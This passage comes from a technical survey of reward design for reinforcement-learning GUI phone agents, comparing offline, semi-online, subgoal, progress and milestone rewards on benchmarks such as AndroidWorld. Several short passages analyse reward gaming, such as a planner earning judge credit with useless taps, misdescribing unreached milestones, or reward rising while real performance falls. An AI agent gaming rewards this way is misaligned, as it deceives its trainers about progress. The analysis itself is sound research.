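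*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It suggests that attempts tend to either go fine or go badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) uses the same baseline to explain why a low score on long tasks is not in itself evidence of a special weakness in planning. If errors are independent, an agent that completes 80% of single repairs should complete four in a row only 41% of the time. Later steps may also be harder in themselves or because of the accumulated history.

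Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of steps that are harder in themselves in *GUI Exploration Lab*. They built a simulated app of pages linked by icons with arbitrary names, and asked a 7-billion-parameter model to get from one page to another. The model had already seen every individual link in supervised training. They then trained it on recorded steps, rewarding the right action type, a click inside the right box, the right icon name in the explanation and the right format. They tested it on routes in a part of the app where it had practised only single links.

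| Clicks needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 99.7% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Then step reward | 99.7% | 59.7% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

If clicking were the only difficulty, 99.7% accuracy would give 98% success over seven clicks. The steep fall in success must come mostly from difficulty in choosing which icon leads towards a distant page. The step reward helped with that and raised overall success from 14.3% to 17.2%, but the model still almost never completed the longest routes.

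### A guarantee that shrinks with every step

Yang, Wu and colleagues, who trained GUI-Libra, derive a lower limit on task success from step accuracy:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

- J is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action on a recorded screen. This is its step accuracy.
- η is the average probability that it takes a valid action that the recording doesn't contain, such as the tap on the search icon in the dark-mode task.
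- C measures how much the agent's own screens differ from the expert's. For every step and screen, divide the probability that the agent is on that screen at that step by the screen's share of the expert data. C is the largest of these ratios.

In the proof, the chance of an invalid action is 1 − M − η on recorded screens and at most C times as large at any one step of a live attempt. The chance of at least one invalid action in H steps is therefore at most HC(1 − M − η). Yang, Wu and colleagues assume that an attempt fails only if it includes an invalid action, so this limit also applies to the chance of failure.

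With C = 1, M = 0.90 and η = 0.06, the chance of an invalid action is 4% per step.

| Steps | Guaranteed success | Success if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 66% |
| 20 | 20% | 44% |
| 30 | None | 29% |

The guaranteed success rate is lower than the rate calculated by assuming independent errors because it allows for the worst case, in which every error ruins a different attempt. It falls to zero at 25 steps.

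Even these numbers are optimistic, because they take C to be 1, which is true only if the agent meets the same mix of screens at every step as the expert data contain overall. Suppose the data consist of the six-step alarm recording. Each screen makes up a sixth of the data, but an agent that copies the expert perfectly is always on the first screen at step 1. That is six times the screen's share of the data, so C is 6. With 4% invalid actions, the formula gives 1 − 6 × 6 × 0.04 = −0.44, which guarantees nothing because it is below zero.

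The proof also requires that the agent never reaches a state missing from the expert data. A state includes the instruction and the history as well as the screen, so one tap on Cancel or a valid detour through the search page could break this condition. The bound therefore does not cover unfamiliar error states, where a long attempt is most likely to fail.

An agent can also fail without taking an invalid action. AndroidWorld attempts in this study end after 20 steps, so an agent could run out of steps while making slow but valid progress. The formula gives only a lower limit, so an agent that makes many errors and corrects them could do far better than that limit. Yang, Wu and colleagues conclude that step accuracy predicts task success when C stays bounded and η stays small or stable. C and η are sensible things to watch, but a lower limit isn't enough to establish that the agent with the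 higher step accuracy will finish more tasks.

One argument for a KL penalty is that it limits how much C and η can change. If the KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε in every state, C can rise by at most H√(2ε)/ρ, where ρ is the rarest state's share of the data. For 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and 40,000 equally common states, this limit is more than 100,000. The argument is a reason to try the penalty, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

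### The same recordings, trained in different ways

In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether offline step rewards carry over to live tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same recorded phone tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, offline GRPO with a step reward, and their own method, semi-online reinforcement learning. The UI-S1 model received supervised training and then semi-online training.

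The first two columns of scores below give accuracy on single recorded steps, and the other four give success on whole tasks in live environments. AITW-Gen and AITW-Web contain general and web tasks on Android, and MiniWob++ contains small web-page exercises.

| Training | AndroidControl, high-level | GUI-Odyssey | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 52.4% | 14.9% | 50.5% | 28.8% | 54.0% |
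| Supervised | 56.1% | 43.2% | 21.7% | 58.9% | 28.5% | 46.7% |
| Offline RL | 59.0% | 48.7% | 15.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 53.3% |
| Semi-online RL | 66.8% | 56.3% | 30.4% | 70.2% | 36.3% | 57.6% |
| Supervised, then semi-online RL | 68.2% | 59.5% | 34.0% | 74.3% | 40.2% | 60.9% |

Offline reinforcement learning (RL) raised step accuracy on AndroidControl by 6.3 points, but raised task success on AndroidWorld by only 0.8 points, or about one task. It lowered the score on AITW-Web by 9 points. Supervised training led to lower step accuracy on AndroidControl than offline RL, but to more completed tasks on AndroidWorld.

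On AndroidControl, offline RL made the model better at choosing the type of action in the recording, but worse at locating where to perform it. The share of steps with the right action type rose from 62.2% to 69.7%, while grounding accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, so the gain on this benchmark also didn't come from better clicking.

This is strong evidence that step accuracy can rise without a matching gain in finished tasks. The evidence that offline RL makes live performance worse is weaker. The fall on MiniWob++ that Lu, Ye and colleagues cite is 0.7 points, equivalent to less than one of the benchmark's 92 tasks, and offline RL raised the score on AITW-Gen by 4.1 points.

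The large fall on AITW-Web is also close in size to the effect of changing the prompt. The untrained model scores 28.8% with the prompt used for this comparison and 20.0% without it. On AndroidWorld the prompt has the opposite effect, and the model scores 14.9% with it and 22.0% without it. This is why UI-S1's gain is 12.0 points in the paper's abstract but 19.1 in its results table. The comparisons within the table remain fair because the trained models share a prompt, but a shift of seven to nine points from wording alone is a reason for caution about any single drop.

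### What semi-online training changes

In ordinary offline training, the agent's history holds correct actions copied from the recording, without any reasoning, while on a live phone it holds the agent's own actions and reasoning. Lu, Ye and colleagues blame poor live results partly on this mismatch and partly on a reward that ignores everything after the current step.

In a semi-online rollout, the agent works through the recording in order:

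1. It sees the first recorded screen, writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
2. If the action matches the recording, it moves on to the next recorded screen, with its own reasoning and action in the history.
3. If the action doesn't match, a patch puts the recorded action into the history instead, and the agent moves on as if it had taken that action.
4. The rollout stops at the end of the recording, or at the next mismatch once the allowed number of patches has run out. UI-S1 allows one patch.

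The agent trains with its own history without a phone, but it never receives the screen that a wrong tap would have opened.

The contents of the history strongly affected the score. Starting from the supervised model, semi-online training reached 30.0% on AndroidWorld without patches and 34.0% with one patch that contained no reasoning. When another model wrote reasoning for the patched action, the score fell to 24.6%. When the agent wrote the reasoning itself, with the correct action as a hint, the score was 31.4%. Lu, Ye and colleagues think the other model's style of reasoning differed too much from the agent's own.

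The reward for each step is still a simple rule:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × type + 0.5 × exact match

As in InfiGUI-R1, the later terms count only if the earlier ones are right. A well-formed tap in the wrong place gets 0.5, and a fully correct action gets 1. The agent then receives partial credit for the steps that follow, through a discounted return:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

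The sum ends with the first mismatched step. With γ = 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before it. Suppose attempt A gets all six alarm steps right, while attempt B taps the wrong hour at step 4 and stops there.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: return | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B: reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | | |
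| B: return | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.5 | | |

At step 3 both attempts open the 6:30 alarm, so a plain step reward gives them the same score. Their returns differ because of what happened next. The reasoning at step 3 may also have differed, and it stays in the history. If the agent noted in attempt A, but not in B, that it still had to change the hour, training on the returns can reinforce that note.

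The method turns these returns into two advantages and adds them. The step-level advantage compares returns at the same step across attempts, and the episode-level advantage compares whole attempts. With only A and B in the group, the step-level advantages at step 3 are +1 and −1. If the episode-level advantages are also +1 and −1, the totals are +2 and −2. This is a crude way to assign blame, because B's tap at step 3 was correct. But A made the same tap, so the two totals cancel out for the tap itself, and the model learns mainly from the difference in reasoning.

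The published formula for the episode-level score uses only the return at the last step, which would be just that step's reward. This is probably a mistake, because changing γ affected the results even in runs without a step-level advantage.

Credit for later steps seems to matter. Lu, Ye and colleagues compared nine settings with γ = 0.5 and nine with γ = 0 on Semi-Online Performance, a test in which the agent works through AndroidControl tasks with its own history and fails at the first mismatch. The agent completed 13.8% to 15.4% of tasks with γ = 0.5 and 10.2% to 12.5% with γ = 0.

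Like offline RL, UI-S1 compares each action with a recording, but it differs in the history it uses and how it spreads credit across steps. Even without supervised training, it completes about twice as many AndroidWorld tasks as the offline version, so the scoring rule is not the only cause of the offline model's failure. Semi-online training also raised AndroidWorld success at other model sizes, from 5.0% to 13.1% with 3 billion parameters and from 28.3% to 38.9% with 32 billion. A follow-up, *SOLAR-RL* (2026), keeps the semi-online approach and adds credit that depends on the outcome of the attempt.

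Some of the improvement could come from higher step accuracy. Yang, Wu and colleagues list about 75,000 steps in 14,000 AndroidControl recordings, or a little over five steps each. If every task took five independent steps, semi-online RL's step accuracy of 66.8% would complete 13% of tasks, and offline RL's 59.0% would complete 7%. On Semi-Online Performance, the actual figures were 16.0% and 10.5%. The difference between the two methods is about what compounding step accuracy would produce, even without any special skill at long tasks.

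Oddly, offline RL helped little compared with no training. By the same arithmetic, raising step accuracy from 52.7% to 59.0% should increase success from 4% to 7%, but Semi-Online Performance rose only from 9.1% to 10.5%, and AndroidWorld success hardly changed.

### Offline rewards that did improve live results

GUI-Libra is the main counterexample. It is also trained offline, with a reward for matching single recorded actions. Yang, Wu and colleagues first trained the 3-billion-parameter model on supervised data with extra weight on actions, then applied GRPO with different KL penalties.

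| 3-billion-parameter model | Multimodal-Mind2Web, step accuracy | AndroidControl, high-level, step accuracy | AndroidWorld, task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.4% | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| After supervised training | 32.0% | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Then GRPO, no KL penalty | 43.8% | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Then GRPO, KL weight 0.001 | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Then GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 43.4% | 51.5% | 21.7% |
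| Then GRPO, KL weight 0.05 | 41.4% | 49.8% | 20.0% |

The model completed 15 of the 115 AndroidWorld tasks after supervised training, 25 after GRPO without a KL penalty and 29 after GRPO with the best penalty. Offline step rewards therefore accounted for most of the improvement. They also helped after ordinary supervised training. A model trained that way scored 5.2% before reinforcement learning, and comparable models scored 17.4% after GRPO without the penalty and 20.9% with it.

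The penalty's own effect is less certain. Agents trained with it finished four more tasks in each of these two comparisons, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. A larger penalty removed the benefit.

The training curves give another reason to use the penalty. The reward rose in much the same way with and without it, but without it, scores on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld eventually fell while the reward kept rising, and the model's answers became much less varied.

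This didn't happen when Yang, Wu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on grounding alone. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro rose for about 200 training steps and then held steady, even without a KL penalty. This is consistent with the problem coming from combining steps into a task, or from penalising valid alternatives, rather than from rewarding clicks as such.

### Why the two results might differ

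UI-S1's offline baseline gained about one AndroidWorld task from step rewards, while GUI-Libra gained 10 to 14. The absolute scores aren't comparable, because Yang, Wu and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 7.8%, while the UI-S1 paper reports 14.9% or 22.0%. Adding a module to summarise each step roughly doubled the 7.8% figure, to 15.7%. The difference between the two studies' gains still needs an explanation, and several differences in how they were run could be responsible.

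GUI-Libra's reinforcement learning started with a model that had already received supervised training on 81,000 steps. Lu, Ye and colleagues list supervised training and offline RL as separate baselines, and give no result for offline RL applied to the supervised model. GRPO can reinforce only actions that the model already tries, so earlier training that teaches useful actions could make a large difference. But semi-online RL reached 30.4% without supervised training first, so that stage isn't always necessary.

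For GUI-Libra, Yang, Wu and colleagues filtered out steps with doubtful labels. They used 40,000 steps for reinforcement learning and reduced the share of phone tasks and the number of opening steps, which tend to look alike. UI-S1's best result used 1,000 training samples for its reinforcement learning stage. Cleaner and more varied data should make step rewards more useful, but filtering GUI-Libra's reinforcement learning data raised high-level AndroidControl accuracy by only 0.5 points with one attempt and 3.7 points with four.

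UI-S1 lists a KL penalty weight of 0.0001, a tenth of GUI-Libra's usual value. A weak penalty may have contributed to the offline model's poor result, but it can't explain most of the conflict, because GUI-Libra gained ten tasks with no penalty.

GUI-Libra was trained on long written reasoning that matched the recorded actions. In one example from the UI-S1 paper, the offline model wrote a plan to move to the next app, but its action ended the task. Supervised training on well-matched reasoning might prevent this. But a version of GUI-Libra with no reasoning still improved from 5.2% to 12.2% with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can help without reasoning.

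GUI-Libra gives its model a history of short descriptions of past actions, in both training and live use. In UI-S1's setup, the offline model trains on a history without reasoning, then has to act with its own reasoning in the history. This mismatch could make the move to a live phone unusually hard for that baseline. This is plausible because changing only the reasoning in the patches changed UI-S1's score by almost ten points.

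The initial supervised training and the history seem the most likely explanations, but neither study isolates their effects. Applying offline RL to UI-S1's supervised model, with the same history format in training and testing, would separate these explanations much better than another comparison of finished systems. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained only offline as often brittle on new layouts and unexpected screens, and cites this as a reason for adding live training. GUI-Libra's results suggest that this brittleness varies in degree, since offline training can still produce large gains on live tasks.

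### Predicting live success from recorded steps

In UI-S1's comparison, step accuracy often fails to identify the agent that completes more tasks. AgentCPM-GUI-8B gets 69.2% of high-level AndroidControl steps right and completes 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks. UI-TARS-7B gets 72.5% of steps right, only 3.3 points more, but completes twice as many tasks (33.0%). Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its usual prompt, also completes more tasks than AgentCPM, though it gets only 52.7% of steps right.

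Lu, Ye and colleagues summarise such comparisons with R², the share of the variation in live scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. Yang, Wu and colleagues report correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the R² of a straight-line fit, so the two sets of results can be compared on the same scale.

| Scores compared with AndroidWorld | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| UI-S1: GUI-Odyssey steps | 0.63 | 0.398 |
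| UI-S1: high-level AndroidControl steps | 0.69 | 0.470 |
| UI-S1: Semi-Online Performance | 0.97 | 0.934 |
| GUI-Libra: step accuracy, no KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GUI-Libra: step accuracy, with KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Semi-Online Performance looks like a much better measure than ordinary step accuracy, which makes sense because testing an agent with its own history is closer to live use. But UI-S1's training closely resembles this test, so its models should do well on it, and they also do well on AndroidWorld. This could make scores on the two tests match more closely than they would for agents trained in other ways. An agent also still fails the test if it takes a valid route that differs from the recording.

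The GUI-Libra correlations compare saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models from different points in training, which is a narrower comparison than one between unrelated agents. The reported significance levels imply about 14 versions in each group. With so few versions, a standard test doesn't clearly distinguish a correlation of 0.89 from one of 0.63 (p is about 0.11), and versions from the same training run aren't independent. The KL penalty could plausibly make step accuracy a better predictor of task completion, but the difference between the two correlations is not enough to establish this.

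A model can even do much worse than another on recorded tasks and no worse on live ones. Yan and colleagues also trained a model through live attempts in the simulated app. It scored 67.3% on recorded tasks from familiar parts of the app, compared with 97.6% for the model trained with the step reward. On new live tasks, the two scored about the same, at 17.5% and 17.2% respectively.

Some step scores leave out actions that a task depends on. *Bel* (2026) follows the scoring script released with GUI-R1, which skips recorded steps that have neither a click target nor an argument. The skipped actions include waiting, going back, returning to the home screen and stopping, and they account for 888 steps in its evaluation of GUI-R1-3B. The measure also ignores the name of the action, so an answer that declares the task finished can count as a correct click if it includes a point near the right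 place, even though it would end the attempt on a live phone. The opposite mistake also leads to failure in GUI-Libra's AndroidWorld test, where an agent that saves the alarm at 7:00 but never declares the task finished gets no credit.

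## Whether rewards can teach an agent to break a task into subgoals

Suppose a phone's owner writes "set an alarm for an hour before my first meeting tomorrow". The agent can't set anything until it has found the meeting in the calendar. To finish the task, it may need three different abilities:

- **Naming the next step.** On the home screen, the agent works out that it should open the calendar.
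- **Ordering several subgoals.** It works out that it must read the meeting time, subtract an hour, set the alarm and save it, in that order.
- **Revising the order.** The calendar shows a cancelled meeting, so the agent looks for the next one. Or the clock app already has an inactive alarm at the right time, so the agent only has to switch it on.

Most rewards in papers on GUI agents train only the ability to name the next step, though the papers tend to call this planning or task decomposition.

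### Two plans with the same click

Suppose two answers both tap the Calendar icon. The reasoning in one is to find the meeting time and then set the alarm. The reasoning in the other is to add the alarm as a calendar event, which would produce a reminder instead. A step reward gives both answers the same score, because it depends only on the action:

reward(plan, action) = reward(action)

GRPO then gives both answers the same advantage because the step reward doesn't depend on the plan, and training reinforces the bad plan along with the good one.

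The obvious reply is that plans affect actions. An agent that intends to check the calendar is more likely to tap Calendar than one that intends to open the clock, so good plans should collect more reward over many samples. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of the answers that contain a given plan is

average advantage = (P(right action | plan) − P(right action)) / standard deviation

Suppose half the answers contain a good plan that leads to the right tap 80% of the time, and half contain a bad plan that leads to it 30% of the time. Then 55% of the taps are right, and the standard deviation is 0.50. The good plan gets an average advantage of +0.50 and the bad one −0.50, so training favours the good plan even though no rule scores the plan itself.

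If both plans lead to the Calendar icon equally often, each gets an average advantage of 0, even if one would fail three screens later. In ordinary offline training, that later failure never happens, because the next recorded screen appears whatever the agent planned. Step rewards can therefore reinforce naming the next step, but they do little to teach the agent how to order the steps after it. UI-S1 is a partial exception because its discounted returns give earlier steps some credit for later ones.

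Some direct evidence supports the reply. While building InfiGUI-R1, Liu and colleagues looked for steps where the untrained model chose the wrong action when given only the overall goal, but the right one when also given the annotated instruction for that step. They used these "reasoning bottleneck" steps for supervised training. On such steps, the model lacks only the knowledge of what to do next, though Liu and colleagues don't say how common these steps are.

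The reply also assumes that the action follows from the stated plan, but often it doesn't. Qu and colleagues found a mismatch in about a quarter of the GUI-Owl-7B answers they checked. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) distinguishes two such failures in phone agents. In an execution gap, the reasoning is right but the action is wrong. In a reasoning gap, the action is right but the reasoning doesn't support it, and a step reward still gives full credit.

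### Training a planner through another model's clicks

Plan and action are linked much more tightly when separate models plan and click. In *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that receives the owner's request, a summary of progress and the current screenshot, and writes one instruction, such as "tap the Alarms tab". An executor with fixed weights receives only that instruction and the screen, and chooses the action. A third model updates the summary.

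The planner's reward combines a format score with a score for the executor's action. It does not score the planner's instruction itself, because Deng and colleagues think there is no objective standard for doing so. But the executor doesn't receive the goal, so it will rarely take the right action after a wrong instruction.

They tested the system on three sets of recorded phone tasks, with GUI-R1-7B as the executor.

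| Set-up | AITZ | AMEX | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B alone | 30.6% | 43.7% | 38.8% |
| With GPT-5 | 40.6% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| With the trained planner and summary model | 43.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% |

Deng and colleagues present these figures as performance on long tasks, but they take the 38.8% from the GUI-R1 paper, which scores single steps. So the other figures are probably step accuracies too.

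The gain of 15 points on GUI-Odyssey is good evidence that a planner can improve without anyone scoring its plans. The reward may account for only part of the gain, because the planner and the summary model first received supervised training, and a written summary could help by itself. The scores also measure the executor's actions, so the quality of the instructions can only be inferred. The planner could game the reward by learning phrases that suit one executor, but Deng and colleagues also report gains with other executors.

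Results for a single model are less encouraging. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO, rewarding actions that matched those of a stronger model, Kimi-K3. On AndroidWorld, success in one attempt rose from 40.5% to 52.6%, but the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts stayed at 55.2%. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that often involve several apps, success in one attempt fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, a loss of about four tasks that could be due to chance. The agent seems to have become more consistent without learning to solve a wider range of tasks.

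Zhang and colleagues had more success when they trained the reasoning directly. Kimi-K3 wrote guidance for each screen in the agent's own attempts, and the agent learned to answer without the guidance as it would have answered with it. This raised AndroidWorld success from 49.1% to 61.2%, and adding notes on what to remember raised it to 67.2%. The training covered the action as well as the reasoning, so these results don't directly compare rewarding plans with rewarding clicks. But guidance specific to each step was much more useful than giving the agent the same guidance on the whole attempt at every step, which resulted in only 51.7% success.

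### Scoring the subgoal in InfiGUI-R1

Liu and colleagues put the subgoal itself into InfiGUI-R1's reward. During training, a small language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts the subgoal it implies. It then rates how well this matches the instruction that AndroidControl's annotators wrote for that step, from 1 to 10, or gives 0 if it can't find a subgoal. The subgoal reward is the rating divided by 10. The task term of the reward is

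task = 0.2 × type + 0.8 × arguments, if the action is fully right

task = 0.2 × type + 0.2 × subgoal, otherwise

The total reward is 0.1 for correct formatting plus 0.9 times the task term.

| Well-formed answer | Task term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right action, any subgoal or none | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Right type, wrong arguments, perfect subgoal | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Right type, wrong arguments, no subgoal | 0.2 | 0.28 |
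| Wrong type, perfect subgoal | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Wrong type, no subgoal | 0 | 0.10 |

The subgoal affects the reward only when the action is wrong, because a correct action gets the full reward regardless of the reasoning. The reward therefore still doesn't favor good reasoning over bad among successful answers.

Suppose the agent should tap the 6:30 alarm, and all four of its answers tap in the wrong place. Two answers state the right subgoal and get a reward of 0.46, while the other two state none and get 0.28. InfiGUI-R1's training method subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. The advantages are therefore +0.12 and −0.12, and the model learns to state the right subgoal. Without the subgoal reward, all four answers would get 0.28 and the model would learn nothing from them.

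If one of the two answers without a subgoal had hit the alarm, it would get +0.60, the two misses with the right subgoal would get −0.12 each, and the other miss would get −0.36. Training would still discourage the misses with the right subgoal, but less strongly.

An agent could game this reward by writing a plausible instruction and ignoring it, or by listing several so that the scoring model might pick the right one. This would add at most 0.18 to its reward, and a correct action always scores at least 0.54 more than a wrong one, so the agent never benefits from failing on purpose. A more serious limitation is that the annotation covers only one step. "Open the calendar" can get a perfect rating even if the agent has no plan for what to do there. A sensible subgoal on a different route is likely to get a low rating, just as its action gets no credit if it doesn't match the recording.

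InfiGUI-R1 scored 71.1% on the high-level version of AndroidControl, slightly above the 68.9% of UI-TARS-2B, the best earlier model of similar size. The April 2025 version of the paper has no ablation that removes the subgoal reward and reports no subgoal ratings from before or after training, so the score doesn't establish that the agent became better at choosing subgoals. Its supervised training in reasoning, its practice at recovering from errors or its 10,000 training trajectories from AndroidControl could also explain the score.

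### A judge for the planner's instructions

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-Agent*, trained both a planner and an action model. The planner again writes one instruction at a time, but part of its reward now comes from a direct judgment of that instruction:

reward = 0.4 × format + 0.3 × action match + 0.3 × judge

The action match is 1 if the action model, following the instruction, takes the same action as a larger reference agent. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters.

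Wu and colleagues describe the judge as estimating whether a subgoal is likely to contribute to long-term success, but the criteria in its prompt are much weaker. An instruction passes if it is a single action, fits the current screen, refers to an element that is present, and involves typing only when the keyboard is open. "Open Chrome and search" scores 0 because it contains two steps. Tapping the back button on a page of hotel search results scores 1, although the prompt describes this action as unrelated to the task. The judge therefore rejects plans of more than one step and accepts irrelevant steps that the agent can carry out.

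A planner could exploit this by always asking for a tap that is possible but useless, which earns 0.4 for format and 0.3 from the judge. Suppose that none of six instructions leads to a matching action. Three are possible but useless and score 0.7, and the other three are impossible and score 0.4. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the three possible instructions had fully succeeded.

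The rule for matching clicks may make such groups common, because it accepts only clicks within 0.002 of the reference click. The sample data give coordinates as fractions of the screen, so on a phone 1,092 pixels wide, a click could be off by only about two pixels horizontally. Either the published value is a mistake or the rule rejects many good clicks.

Wu and colleagues tested the agent on 96 general phone tasks from AITW.

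| Agent | Task success |
|---|---|
| One 3B model, untrained | 1.6% |
| Two 3B models, untrained | 60.0% |
| Two 3B models, supervised training | 67.6% |
| Two 3B models, reinforcement learning | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o in both roles, untrained | 79.8% |

Splitting the work between two models added 58 points before any training, and reinforcement learning added another 28. Wu and colleagues didn't test the three parts of the reward separately, so the judge's contribution to the 28-point gain is unknown. They infer better decomposition from task success and the kinds of failure that remain.

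Planner size made a large difference on AndroidWorld. With a trained 7-billion-parameter action model, the agent completed 31.9% of tasks using a trained 7-billion-parameter planner and 56.5% using an untrained 72-billion-parameter planner.

### Rewards for progress

A progress reward can take more than one step into account. In *ProgRM* (2025), a model estimates how much of the task the agent has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward is the increase:

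reward = progress now − progress k steps ago

With k = 1, the rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first. An agent therefore can't earn extra by repeatedly undoing and redoing a step, if the estimate falls when it undoes the step.

The training labels for this model come from successful attempts at the same task. An algorithm finds the longest sequence of actions, called a recipe, that similar attempts share in the same order. An action that matches the recipe gets a progress label equal to its position in the recipe divided by the recipe's length. Any other action keeps the previous action's label.

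Suppose the recipe for moving the alarm from 6:30 to 7:00 is the usual six taps. An agent opens the timer by mistake, returns to the alarms, and later forgets to set the minutes:

| Action | Clock | Timer | Alarms | 6:30 alarm | Hour 7 | Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress label | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Increase | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The detour to the timer correctly earns nothing. But the published rule still labels the task complete with the alarm set for 7:30, because Save is the sixth step of the recipe. A progress model that learned this pattern would reward an agent for skipping a necessary step.

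*ProgRM* compares several rewards on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app, using a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the screen as text. The cross-page tasks among them require a series of moves between pages, so they come closest to testing whether the agent can order subgoals.

| Training | All 150 tasks | 59 cross-page tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84 completed | 37 completed |
| Step reward, as in GUI-R1 | 87 | 37 |
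| Outcome reward from a learned model | 88 | 43 |
| Progress reward, labels from recipes | 89 | 41 |
| Progress reward, labels from the benchmark's milestones | 93 | 43 |

With recipes, the progress reward led to one more completed task than the outcome reward and two more than the step reward, but these differences are too small to mean much. On the cross-page tasks, neither progress reward beat the outcome reward, but all three beat the step reward by four to six tasks. This suggests that looking beyond the current step helps, but not that estimating progress is the best way to do it. Longer training with the benchmark's milestones raised overall success from 62.0% to 67.3%, but there are no matching longer runs with the other rewards for comparison.

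The paper also measures the error in the progress estimates at the benchmark's milestones. The average error was 0.126 with recipe labels and 0.036 with milestone labels, compared with 0.171 for the outcome model. These figures measure the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of the agent's subgoals. The test also assumes, as the milestone labels do, that progress is spread evenly across the milestones. *The Horizon Gap* warns about training and evaluation signals that share the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

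Some agents learned to take wrong final steps. When a task called for a thumbs-up on an article, agents trained with the outcome reward or the recipe-based reward sometimes gave a thumbs-down, and their reward models sometimes gave this a high score.

Spreading the credit over more steps lowered success from 62.0% at k = 1 to 54.0% at k = 3. With k = 3, a useless tap right after a useful one also earns credit for the progress the useful tap made.

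### Rewards for milestones

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for reaching milestones during online training. A language model writes the list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from a successful attempt. A text-similarity model compares a description of each of the agent's actions with the next milestone. If the two are similar enough, the agent receives the similarity score as its reward and moves on to the following milestone.

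In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone receive the milestone reward. In a failed attempt that reaches k of K milestones, every step receives k/K, and steps that reach a milestone also receive a bonus. The weight of the milestone reward shrinks as training continues, so the outcome reward gradually dominates.

Zheng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the rewards on AndroidWorld. In the table, the process reward is a score that another model assigns to each step.

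| Training | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 14.3% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 9.5% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Milestone reward | 44.0% | 19.0% |

The milestone agent completed 51 tasks, compared with 46 for the agent trained with the outcome reward, which is an encouraging overall gain. The evidence about long tasks is very weak, although Zheng and colleagues say the results on hard tasks demonstrate that the method is uniquely effective for long tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with only 21 hard tasks, of which the milestone agent completed four, the untrained model three and the outcome agent two. The breakdown by difficulty also implies that the outcome agent completed 42 tasks in all, not the 46 in the main results.

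The process reward may have done poorly because a step's value often depends on other steps. *StainFlow* (2026) notes that a judge with only local context tends to misjudge such steps. In the meeting example, opening the calendar looks like a mistake to a judge that expects an alarm. Milestones avoid this problem if they include reading the meeting time.

The milestone reward measures whether the agent reached intermediate results, but not whether its reasoning contained a good plan. The agent can also earn credit without making progress. An agent that reaches half the milestones and then taps back and forth earns 0.5 for every useless tap. If the agent writes the action descriptions, it could also describe a milestone it hasn't reached.

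The fixed order can also penalise a sensible plan. Suppose the owner asks for an alarm and a timer, and the milestones list the alarm first. An agent that starts the timer first gets no credit for it, because the method doesn't check for the timer until the alarm is set.

### Credit up to the first mistake

*SOLAR-RL* assigns credit across a whole recorded task without running the agent on a phone. The model gives eight answers at each recorded step. The method joins the first answer from every step into one attempt, the second answers into another, and so on. It cuts each attempt at the first action that doesn't match the expert's closely enough, then gives the attempt a score:

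attempt score = average step score + steps reached / steps in recording + 1 if completed

The valid steps before the first mistake get positive rewards, and the mistake gets a negative one. The method adjusts the positive rewards so that they add up to the attempt score.

A perfect attempt at the six-step alarm task scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so each step gets 0.5. An attempt that fails completely at step 4 scores 0.75 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.42. Leaving out a small penalty for length, the mistake gets −1, so the three correct steps share 2.42 and get 0.81 each. The same three taps therefore get a higher step reward in the failed attempt than in the perfect one. The method partly corrects for this by also giving every step the attempt's score, which is 3 for the perfect attempt and 1.42 for the failed one.

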